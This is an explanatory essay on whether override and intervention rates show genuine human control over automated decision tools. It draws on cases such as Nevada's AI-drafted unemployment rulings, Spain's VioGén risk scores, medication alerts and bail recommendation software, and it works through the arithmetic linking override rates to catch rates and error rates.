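# Override and intervention rates as measures of real human control

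## What does it mean to decide when a machine has already proposed an answer?

Human oversight means having people monitor an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. Agencies, hospitals and companies that use such systems often say that a person, not the machine, makes the final decision. As evidence they may cite an override rate, which is the number of outputs that people rejected or replaced before the outputs took effect, divided by the number they could have rejected or replaced. An intervention rate is broader and counts every human action that changed what the machine was doing or had proposed. Both rates record what people did, but it is harder to tell from a log how much control they had.

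When Nevada's unemployment agency turns down a claim, the worker can appeal to a state employee called a referee, who hears the evidence and writes a decision. In March 2026 the agency was preparing to hand much of the writing to a tool run by Google. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a process in which the tool reviews the hearing record and documents, checks the relevant state law and produces a ruling, which the referee must sign. If the referee disagrees, according to TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI*, the document goes back for revision and the agency investigates what happened.

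Suppose a tool drafts a ruling that denies benefits to a cook who walked out of her job, and the referee deciding her appeal reads the draft and signs it. To judge whether the decision was the referee's own, we would need to know what would have happened if the draft had been wrong. If the referee would have noticed and changed it, the referee had some control over the outcome. But if the referee would have signed anything that looked like a ruling, the tool's draft determined the outcome. This is nominal involvement, in which a person formally approves outputs but the result would be the same whatever that person thought.

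The timings give some reason to worry. The tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, and an agency spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that human review adds another 10 to 30. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whom Okemwa quotes at Windows Central, said the hoped-for time saving "only happens if the review is very cursory." That goes a little too far, because officials hoped to cut time spent writing, as Gizmodo reported in 2024, and a referee who conducted the hearing has heard the witnesses before any draft arrives. Half an hour could be plenty for a simple appeal. But the tool saves the most time on long, document-heavy appeals, where half an hour allows the least thorough checking.

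### Signing off and stepping in

Overrides, edits, interruptions and takeovers are all interventions. In an override, a person rejects or replaces a machine's output before it takes effect, as when the referee throws out the denial and awards the cook her benefits. An edit changes part of the output and keeps the rest. An interruption stops a process that is already running, and in a takeover the person starts doing the machine's task. Agreement means only that the person's final decision matches the machine's output, whether the referee worked through the evidence to the same answer or skipped to the last page.

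Edits and overrides can be hard to tell apart. A referee might fix a wrong citation, which is a small edit, or change "ineligible" to "eligible", which alters one word but reverses the outcome of the case. Any count of interventions depends on how the people counting choose to group such changes.

The Nevada referee approves drafts one at a time, and each ruling is held up until the referee signs it. When a person supervises a process, the machine carries on unless the person intervenes. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that can normally complete a whole trip without help. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must stay alert, ready to take over when the car shows a message and sounds a loud alarm. The car does not monitor whether the driver is paying attention. Opportunities to override are also harder to count in the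 car, because each draft is one opportunity, whereas a drive has no fixed number of moments when someone could have grabbed the wheel.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, people take control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, people have to spot the bad output themselves and decide whether to override it. In synergy, people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone well enough that the pair outperforms either the person or the machine working alone. Nevada's arrangement relies at least on error detection, because the system gives no warning when a draft is wrong.

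A machine can also help decide which cases reviewers see. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's welfare department is testing a model that identifies which benefit claims to review, and that the department says staff will make all decisions. The model will have helped select the claims that staff review, though staff may well make every decision about those claims. An override rate calculated from the reviewed claims cannot capture a claim that the model wrongly passed over.

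### Four things an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk, and ask what a person would need to achieve that. They define an overseer as effective if and only if the person meets four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, or a workplace where nobody acts on what the overseer does. An option still counts as real if it is unattractive or rarely needed. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, gives an example. In 2020 England's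 exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm, so its members' opinions could not change the grades.

People seem to notice when they lack a meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without one felt less knowledgeable about a drone's operation, and less causally connected to its crash, than overseers who had one. This finding concerns perception, and people can also feel in control when they press a button that does nothing.

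Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The knowledge need not be perfect. Advisors in Poland's job centres lacked it between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that set how much help they received. The advisors had formal authority to change a category. But as the EDPS recounts, they had heavy workloads and too little training, and they saw the results in a form that made it hard to tell whether a category suited the person. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides, which limited advisors' causal power as well.

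Nevada's tool shows how this can happen even when the output is easy to read. During testing, it sometimes referred to the wrong state law and did not gather information from all the documents in an appeal. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, says both faults are fixed. A referee can catch the first fault by looking up the cited statute, but one who checks only the draft cannot tell that the tool never read a document.

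Self-control here means the capacity to choose any of the available courses of action and carry it out, which includes the capacity to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander. Something similar happened in March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators faulted both the driver's distraction and Uber's design, which did too little to detect or limit such lapses. It is arguable whether the driver could not pay attention or chose not to, and if she chose not to, the case belongs under the fourth condition. Either way, she was not effectively supervising the car in the seconds before the crash.

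Human oversight lacked fitting intentions in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare records and issued debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and in the EDPS's account they had the theoretical power and understanding to override them, but management's targets rewarded the number of notices sent, and many employees processed them without proper review. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person's involvement is real, and it would produce a healthy-looking number of overrides.

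Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so effectiveness amounts to responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, an organization cannot make a reviewer responsible just by adding a signature line. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same problem, which they call an illusion of control: people are held responsible for preventing harm without having the means to prevent it. All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough, which is a gap for anyone who wants a pass mark.

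### Responding to the right reasons

Sterz and colleagues describe what a person needs, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, look at the whole arrangement of people and machines. Writing mainly about autonomous weapons, they propose a "tracking" condition, under which the system's behaviour should respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so that different reasons would have led to different behaviour. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

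Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to explain knowledge. On Nozick's account, knowing something takes more than a true belief with good grounds. You must also be someone who would not have believed it if it were false, and would have believed it if it were true. They illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and got every new picture right. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect the snow instead of the animal, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

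A referee can be right in the same way. If 95 drafts in 100 are sound, a referee who signs all of them is right 95 times, even though the facts of the cases have no effect on the decisions. Varying those facts can show whether a referee responds to them. If the cook had quit because her employer stopped paying her, and if Nevada law treats that as a good reason to quit, the ruling should change. It should not change if only her surname were different. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which responds to temperature but not to humidity.

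Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system can qualify by tracking the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the operator's, provided that someone in the chain of design and use understands the system well enough for its results to trace back to them. So Nevada's tool might apply the legislature's rules faithfully even if the referee's signature were only a formality. "Humans control how the state awards benefits" could then be defensible, but "a referee decides each appeal", the kind of claim organizations tend to make, would be false. People can also disagree about which reasons are relevant, and data about the system will not settle that.

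### Automation bias

Human involvement can become nominal without anyone intending it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Sterz and colleagues note that this is especially likely when the machine is reliable, because it then makes sense to spend attention elsewhere. State senator Skip Daly raised this worry about Nevada's tool: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

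A randomized trial in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured how wrong advice from a chatbot affects trained physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the chatbot ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers gave half of the physicians unaltered recommendations. For the other half, they inserted planted errors (deliberate mistakes meant to test whether a reviewer catches them) in three of the six. Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and those given the altered ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage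 points after adjustment.

The trial had no group working without AI, so some of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. But the lower score also includes three cases in which the advice was sound, so the harm on the doctored cases was presumably worse than the average suggests. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes research on skin disease in which experts were harder to mislead. Lay people trusted the AI's explanations whether they were right or wrong, while clinicians were not misled by incorrect assistance. Expertise may protect people on some tasks, but the physicians in Pakistan were also experts and had taken a course on this danger.

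### Why organizations count

To find out whether its referees would catch a bad draft, an agency would have to watch them work or test them with deliberately bad drafts. It is much easier to count how often they change a draft, because the software that routes drafts to reviewers usually stores both the draft and the signed version. The resulting percentage looks objective, and nobody has to judge whether any particular ruling was right. There is also demand for such a number. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points to a growing body of studies in which people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, and it warns that this comfort can arise even when the human's role is purely symbolic. Regulators want reassurance too, and the EU's AI Act calls for effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

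Nevada was already counting its workers' judgments of the tool before it went live. The state's contract with Google required a 90% success rate, meaning that state workers judged the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. This rate uses agreement as a proxy for accuracy. If the workers lean towards accepting whatever the tool produces, the rate rises without the tool getting any better. Once the tool is in service, the state's assurance that people remain in charge depends on those same workers' willingness to disagree with it. What can a count of their disagreements establish about whether they are in control?

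## How often do people override, and are they right when they do?

Recorded override rates range from about 5% to more than 95%. Spanish police officers who score the danger to women abused by a partner are near the bottom, and doctors who see a warning when prescribing a drug are near the top. These two rates count different things, so they don't show that the doctors are more independent than the officers.

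### Scores that people rarely change

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a current or former partner will be attacked again. Her protection depends on the score. Officers discreetly check on women with the lowest scores from time to time and give an alarm button to those with the highest, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Officers can raise a score by hand if they see a greater risk. They accept the scores about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), so the override rate is roughly 5% of scored cases.

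Several sources report that officers accept Viogén's risk scores 95% of the time, which makes the figure look better established than it is. AlgorithmWatch attributes it to a 2014 study. Eticas's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that began in 2021, also reports 95%, but the later figures may repeat the earlier one. Eticas's findings in the AI Incident Database describe the remaining 5% as cases in which officers raised the risk, a share that falls when they feel overworked. A count of increases leaves out cases in which an officer thought a score was too high but didn't change it.

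Some of the scores that police accepted were badly wrong. According to The Star, about 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, reported being harmed again. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the program had assessed, 55 of the victims had scores of negligible or low. Because the review covered only women who were killed, it cannot show what share of all low scores were mistaken. It also does not show whether officers had evidence at the time that should have changed the scores.

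It is even harder to tell whether officers were right in the 5% of cases where they raised the score. If an officer moves a woman from low risk to high, she gets closer protection, and nothing happens to her, the officer may have overestimated the danger, or the protection may have worked.

Catalonia's prisons use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend after release. Professionals make the final decision on parole, but their evaluation matches the program's in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, which gives no exact figure. Eticas says staff seem to accept the program's evaluation by default, but a match alone cannot establish that.

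One hint that staff may defer to the program comes from Castillo Ocaranza, who researches algorithmic fairness and reports that RisCanvi is about as accurate as human experts but tends to be more lenient. If staff formed their own view first, we would expect them to replace the program's answer with a stricter one fairly often. Frequent agreement therefore suggests that some of them move towards the program's answer, though it could also mean that most inmates are easy to assess.

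### Warnings that people usually dismiss

Hospital software checks prescriptions as doctors enter them and warns of problems such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. A doctor overrides a warning by going ahead with the prescription. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

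Part of the contrast with VioGén comes from how each system counts doing nothing. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examines a Seoul emergency department where warnings appear as text on the screen and need no response. A doctor who never reads them has an override rate of 100%, while a Spanish officer who never thinks about the VioGén scores has a rate of zero.

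An override rate can also change a lot depending on which alerts are counted. Among the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, one by Nanji and colleagues covered six types of alert for hospital inpatients. Prescribers overrode 46.2% of the alerts overall, but 81.9% of allergy warnings, 68.2% of drug interaction warnings and 51.9% of duplicate drug warnings. These three rates are all above the overall figure, so prescribers must have overridden the other types less often. If a hospital reported only its allergy warnings, its doctors would seem far more inclined to override alerts than doctors at a hospital that reported all six types, even if both groups behaved the same way.

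Logs can also misclassify what people did. In an earlier study at the same Seoul hospital, Park's team calculated an override rate of 61.9% from the software's log, which recorded an override only when the doctor left the order unchanged. For the 2022 study, they read patients' records and found that many doctors had deleted an order after a warning and then entered it again. They counted any identical order within 48 hours as an override. Of the 382 alerts they examined, the log classed 200 as overridden and 182 as accepted, but the records showed 355 overrides, a rate of 92.9%. At least 155 of the "accepted" warnings had therefore not changed what the doctor prescribed. The researchers deliberately sampled from 20 drug warnings that doctors often override, so the 92.9% rate does not describe the department's alerts as a whole.

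Doctors who override an alert may only be postponing a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243 (59.6%). In 650 of those overrides, the doctor chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" or said they would review the chart or talk to the patient, so they had not yet rejected the advice. Another 182 times, doctors pressed a separate button for a reminder at the next visit, and those count as deferrals, not overrides.

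Even for a single kind of alert, the override rate can depend heavily on the patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines warnings about common painkillers for people whose genes affect how quickly they break the drugs down. Emergency staff overrode 4% of the warnings and rheumatologists 57%. Prescribers overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had a record of taking such a drug before, but only 37 of 949, or about 4%, when there was no such record. The gap between specialties may therefore reflect their patients more than their temperament, since rheumatologists probably see more people who already take these painkillers. If a patient has tolerated a drug for years, that is a fairly good reason to dismiss a warning about it.

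### Auditing the overrides

Researchers usually ask clinicians to judge from the patient's records whether dismissing a warning was right. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that these clinicians approved of ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

Nanji and colleagues also studied outpatients. Prescribers overrode warnings about allergies, the patient's age and kidney function at almost the same rate, between 77% and 79%. Auditors judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 39% of the age overrides and 12% of the kidney overrides. The override rates alone would have given no reason to worry about the kidney warnings in particular.

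An audit can also make people look better than they are. Park's panel of a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse considered only 28 of the 382 Seoul alerts clinically relevant. Doctors responded appropriately to 353 alerts (92.4%), mostly by overriding irrelevant ones. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have responded appropriately to 354. The actual doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts.

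Even people who override warnings frequently can be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* examined the 62 primary-care providers who most often overrode warnings about drug interactions, reviewing eight overrides from each. The auditors judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The hospitals had already screened out many unimportant warnings, which should have left fewer good reasons to override. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as dangerously low blood pressure.

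All these percentages depend on the auditors, who do not always agree. Kappa measures agreement between raters and is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Most of the studies in Poly's review that measured kappa found high agreement, between 0.79 and 0.97. In Park's panel, kappa was only 0.28 on whether the doctor's response was appropriate, before the members settled their differences by discussion.

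### Selective labels

An auditor can judge a prescription from the patient's records, but a bail decision depends on predicting what a defendant will do. The judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and releasing someone is a good decision if they return to court and stay out of trouble. If the judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the outcome, or "label", exists only for people the judge released.

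Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. Software scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the software would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

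The share of judges who did worse than the software could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, because no one observed how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The two ends of this range come from assuming either that all of them would have behaved perfectly or that all would have missed court or committed a crime.

Angelova and colleagues first needed a fair comparison. A judge who releases very few people will see little misconduct, even if that judge has no talent for telling who is risky. So they compared each judge with the software at the same release rate:

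Δ = M(judge) − M(software)

M(judge) is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. M(software) is what that share would have been if the same proportion of defendants had been released in order of their software scores, lowest first. If Δ is above zero, the judge's departures from the software's ranking made decisions less accurate. A judge who follows the ranking exactly gets a Δ of zero, whatever proportion of defendants they release.

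M(judge) can be calculated from the court's records, but M(software) has to be estimated, because the software would have released some people whom judges detained. The researchers relied on the fact that defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. In an invented example, among all defendants below some risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 14% of those released, while judges who release 90% see it from 16%. Extending that line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 18% if everyone in the group were released. The researchers repeated this for a range of risk scores, to match each judge's own release rate.

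On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the software, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main result.

The method assumes that the line is extended correctly and that judges are evaluated against the right goal. The first assumption looks reasonable because many judges released most of the low-scoring defendants, so the line did not have to be extended far, and other ways of drawing it gave similar answers. The second is safer in this court than it would be in most, since the law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results also held when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests.

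Employers also never learn how a rejected applicant would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, and managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires.

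Each time a manager hired someone, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every better-rated applicant in the same pool who went unhired. They divided the exceptions by the largest number the manager could have made with that pool, and the average was 22%. The share of hires that went against the test can differ from this figure, because a manager who hires the only yellow applicant over 100 higher-rated greens makes one hire but 100 exceptions.

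They then asked whether managers who made more exceptions hired people who stayed longer in the job, which mattered to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, hires stayed for 6% to 7% less time. Hires should have stayed longer if managers were overruling the test because of something they noticed in the interview. This comparison uses only people who were hired, so it does not need the missing outcomes. It assumes that managers at the same location faced similar applicants, but nobody assigned applicants to managers at random.

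Managers sometimes passed over a higher-rated applicant and then hired that person in a later month, which made some of the missing outcomes observable. Applicants rated green or yellow who had been passed over for a red stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the red did. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on. The people hired later may also have been the more promising of those passed over, which would make the test look better than it is.

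Another difficulty is that the data did not include job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow would seem to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this should happen less often, and found the same pattern. They also checked whether managers were choosing people who would work faster but leave sooner, and found no sign in the available output records that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

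Sales forecasting mostly avoids selective labels, because the company finds out what it sold whether or not anyone changes a forecast. However, a forecast that is far too low could leave shelves empty and hold sales down. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, compared 66,068 statistical forecasts at four companies with the final versions staff agreed on and with actual sales. Staff changed 92% of the forecasts at a food company, but between 8% and 14% at a retailer.

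The overrides here are changes to numerical forecasts, and the overall rate depends on how one averages across the companies. Pooling all the forecasts gives 19%, because more than four-fifths of them came from the retailer, which had a low adjustment rate. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that staff at the same four companies adjusted 75% of forecasts on average, which is possible only if the manufacturers get most of the weight. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, so their low rate may reflect a lack of time more than trust in the software.

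*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that forecast adjustments helped on average at three of the four companies. Fildes and Goodwin put the gain at those three at 3.6 percentage points of average error, which is modest for so much work. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often did nothing or made the forecast worse. People were also too optimistic, and more than a third of their upward changes went in the wrong direction. If the three companies had allowed only downward changes, the gain would have exceeded 20 points.

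The retailer's upward adjustments more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin found that the staff were often trying to work out how much stock would cover nearly any level of demand, while the software was predicting the most likely level. The staff therefore scored badly on a task they were not attempting. Anyone who grades overrides against a single outcome can make this mistake, unless the rules say which outcome people are supposed to pursue, as they do in the bail court.

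A larger and more recent analysis is less favourable to the forecasters. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of products. They found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked.

### Habit and skill

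People often override forecasts even though it helps little, and some of this seems to be habit. Fildes and Goodwin saw many tiny changes to forecasts, as though staff wanted to show that they were still doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts that come up early, then accept the later ones once they are tired and feel they have done enough. If that is right, a product's place on the agenda can determine whether anyone intervenes.

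*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a different source of the habit for medication alerts, where repeated false alarms can make overriding automatic and lead clinicians to miss the warnings that matter. The Seoul doctors' overrides of 15 relevant warnings are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because the software didn't prompt the doctors for a reason.

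Averages also hide the people who override well. In the bail study, override rates alone could not distinguish the judges who outperformed the software from those who did worse. Both groups overrode at similar rates, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked similar on the information the software used.

The better and worse judges appear to have differed in how they used information that the software did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they put more weight on a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put far more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. Years on the bench did not distinguish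 the two groups, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

This makes it hard to say what a good override rate would be. If the court told all its judges to override less, it would prevent many bad decisions but also lose the good ones. Letting only the skilled judges override would work better, but Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of skilled judges much more reliably than they could identify them, because most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise.

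Override rates can also change without any change in skill. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

### A bad decision can still be a person's own

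A judge whose overrides are no better than chance still decides who goes to jail, so the bail results don't show that judges lacked control. If the software recommends release and the judge refuses, the defendant is jailed because of the judge's decision. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the judge has causal power but uses it badly.

Less human control can also make decisions more accurate. Most of the 62 judges would have made more accurate decisions if they had followed the software's recommendations while releasing defendants at their usual rate, but their own opinions would no longer have affected which defendants they released. Whether a city should make that trade depends on how much it values having a judge answer for each detention, which a misconduct rate doesn't measure.

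Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires decisions to respond to the relevant reasons. This falls between how often people override and whether they are right. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant because a stranger committed a crime last week has made the decision personally, but for a reason that has nothing to do with the defendant. The skilled judges' overrides come closer to what people presumably want from human control, because they depend on facts about the defendant that the software missed.

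Agreement is harder to interpret, because a recommendation can change a person's decision without the count showing it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides*, explains that the judges' decisions changed even though the software's risk predictions did not. If a judge who would have demanded cash bail sees a recommendation against it and releases the defendant without payment, the log records an agreement. The judge may have found the advice persuasive, or may have felt safer with the software's backing in case something went wrong.

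## How can careful review and no review produce the same override rate?

Imagine three benefits offices that each use a tool to draft rulings, with one reviewer per office. Ana, Ben and Carla each review 1,000 drafts and override 50, so every office reports an override rate of 5%, about the same as the rate for VioGén's risk scores. An auditor then works through all the cases from the evidence and finds these results:

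| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts overridden | 45 | 20 | about 5 |
| Correct drafts overridden | 5 | 30 | about 45 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% | about 5% |
| False-override rate | 0.5% | 3.75% | about 5% |
| Errors let through | 5 | 180 | about 95 |

Ana checks each draft against the file. Ben reads the drafts but misses most errors and often objects to drafts that were fine. Carla rejects every twentieth draft without opening it, so she catches errors only by chance.

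Suppose each draft either grants or denies benefits, so an override corrects a wrong draft but makes a correct one wrong. Compared with having no reviewer, Ana cuts the number of wrong decisions in her office from 50 to 10, while Ben raises it in his from 200 to 210 and Carla raises it in hers from 100 to about 140. For such decisions, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

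### One equation with three unknowns

Every override falls either on a wrong output or on a correct one. The share of all outputs that are both wrong and overridden is the error rate times the catch rate. The share that are correct and overridden is the remaining outputs times the false-override rate. Adding the two gives:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-override rate

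For Ana this is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.0053 = 0.045 + 0.005, or 5%. For Ben it is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.0375 = 0.02 + 0.03, also 5%. The office's log contains only the total, and countless combinations of the other three numbers would produce it.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. The share of people or animals that test positive depends on how common the disease is, how often the test detects it and how often it gives a false alarm. In *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, Lewis and Torgerson (2012) point out that all three are unknown and only the share of positive results is known. They add that researchers still routinely report that share as though it were the share that have the disease.

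If the accuracy of the test is known, the equation can be solved for the amount of disease, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, show step by step. Rearranged for an office, it reads:

error rate = (override rate − false-override rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-override rate)

Carla would override 5% of drafts whether they were all correct or all wrong, so the top and bottom of this fraction are both zero. Edwards and colleagues note that the method fails in this case, when a positive result is as likely for the healthy as for the sick.

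The Seoul emergency department provides real counts for the equation. A warning counts as wrong here if the hospital's panel found it clinically irrelevant, as it did for 354 of the 382 warnings. The doctors overrode 340 of those, a catch rate of 96%, and 15 of the 28 relevant ones, a false-override rate of 54%. Because relevant warnings were so rare, that 54% had little effect on the overall override rate. If the doctors had heeded all 28, it would have been 89% instead of 93%.

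### Auditing only the overrides

An organization might try to improve on the override rate alone by checking whether its overrides were right. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), a consultant's proposal for measuring how workplaces take up AI, reports that organizational researchers have converged on override rate and override accuracy as the two indicators of well-judged trust. If override accuracy means the share of overrides that were right, Ana scores 90%, Ben 40% and Carla about 10%. This is a big improvement because it separates the three reviewers.

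The share of overrides that were correct still does not give the catch rate, which is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer overrode. Ana and Dev each overrode 50 drafts out of 1,000, and each was correct in 45 of those cases. But Dev's tool is much worse than Ana's, and 450 of his drafts were wrong, so he let 405 errors through while she let through five. To find those missed errors, someone has to check a sample of the drafts that Dev accepted.

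Override accuracy also depends heavily on how common errors are. Lewis and Torgerson estimate that just under 1% of the cattle in a herd in the north-east of England have tuberculosis. A blood test detects 90.9% of infected animals and gives a false alarm for 3.5% of healthy ones. An animal in this herd that tests positive has only a 20% chance of being infected, because there are so many more healthy animals than infected ones that most positive results are false alarms.

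A reviewer exactly as accurate as the blood test would look careless in one office and excellent in another, depending on how many drafts were wrong. If just under 1% were wrong, the reviewer would override about 4% of all drafts, and four in five of those overrides would be mistakes. If 20% were wrong, the same reviewer would override 21%, and 87% of the overrides would be right. This is one reason to be cautious about comparing the audits of medication alerts, whose results varied widely. An override rate can also fall because the tool has improved, with no change in the reviewer.

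### What a known error rate adds

An independent audit of a random sample of outputs gives an estimate of the error rate. This doesn't determine the catch rate, but it does limit it. Reviewers cannot have caught more errors than the number of overrides they made, so:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

Suppose Nevada's tool barely meets its contract's 90% standard in service, so 100 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong, and referees override 1% of drafts, or 10 of every 1,000. Even if all 10 overridden drafts were wrong, the referees would have caught only a tenth of the errors. An agency that knew both numbers could not honestly call its referees a reliable safeguard against bad drafts.

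The ceiling on the catch rate is only as accurate as the audit's estimate of the error rate. If auditors check 200 drafts and find 20 wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 15%. With a 1% override rate, the ceiling would then also be somewhere between about 7% and 15%. The auditors also need to reach their own answers before seeing the tool's, or they may underestimate the error rate and set the ceiling too high.

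The catch rate also has a floor if the reviewer is better than chance, meaning that they are more likely to override a wrong output than a correct one. The override rate is a weighted average of the catch rate and the lower false-override rate, so the catch rate can't be below the override rate. Edwards and colleagues describe the equivalent limit for medical tests. Ben's catch rate must be between 5% and 25% (5% ÷ 20%), and it is actually 10%. Ana's could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, so someone who knew only her override rate and her tool's error rate would know almost nothing about her catch rate.

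These limits make it much easier to show that review is bad than that it is good. A very low override rate combined with a high error rate proves that most errors get through. But even a high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers catch most errors, because if there are enough correct outputs, all the overrides could have fallen on them. When the override rate is higher than the error rate, it no longer limits the share of errors that reviewers could have caught, but some of the overrides must have been mistaken. If 2% of drafts are wrong and 5% are overridden, at least 3% of drafts were correct but overridden.

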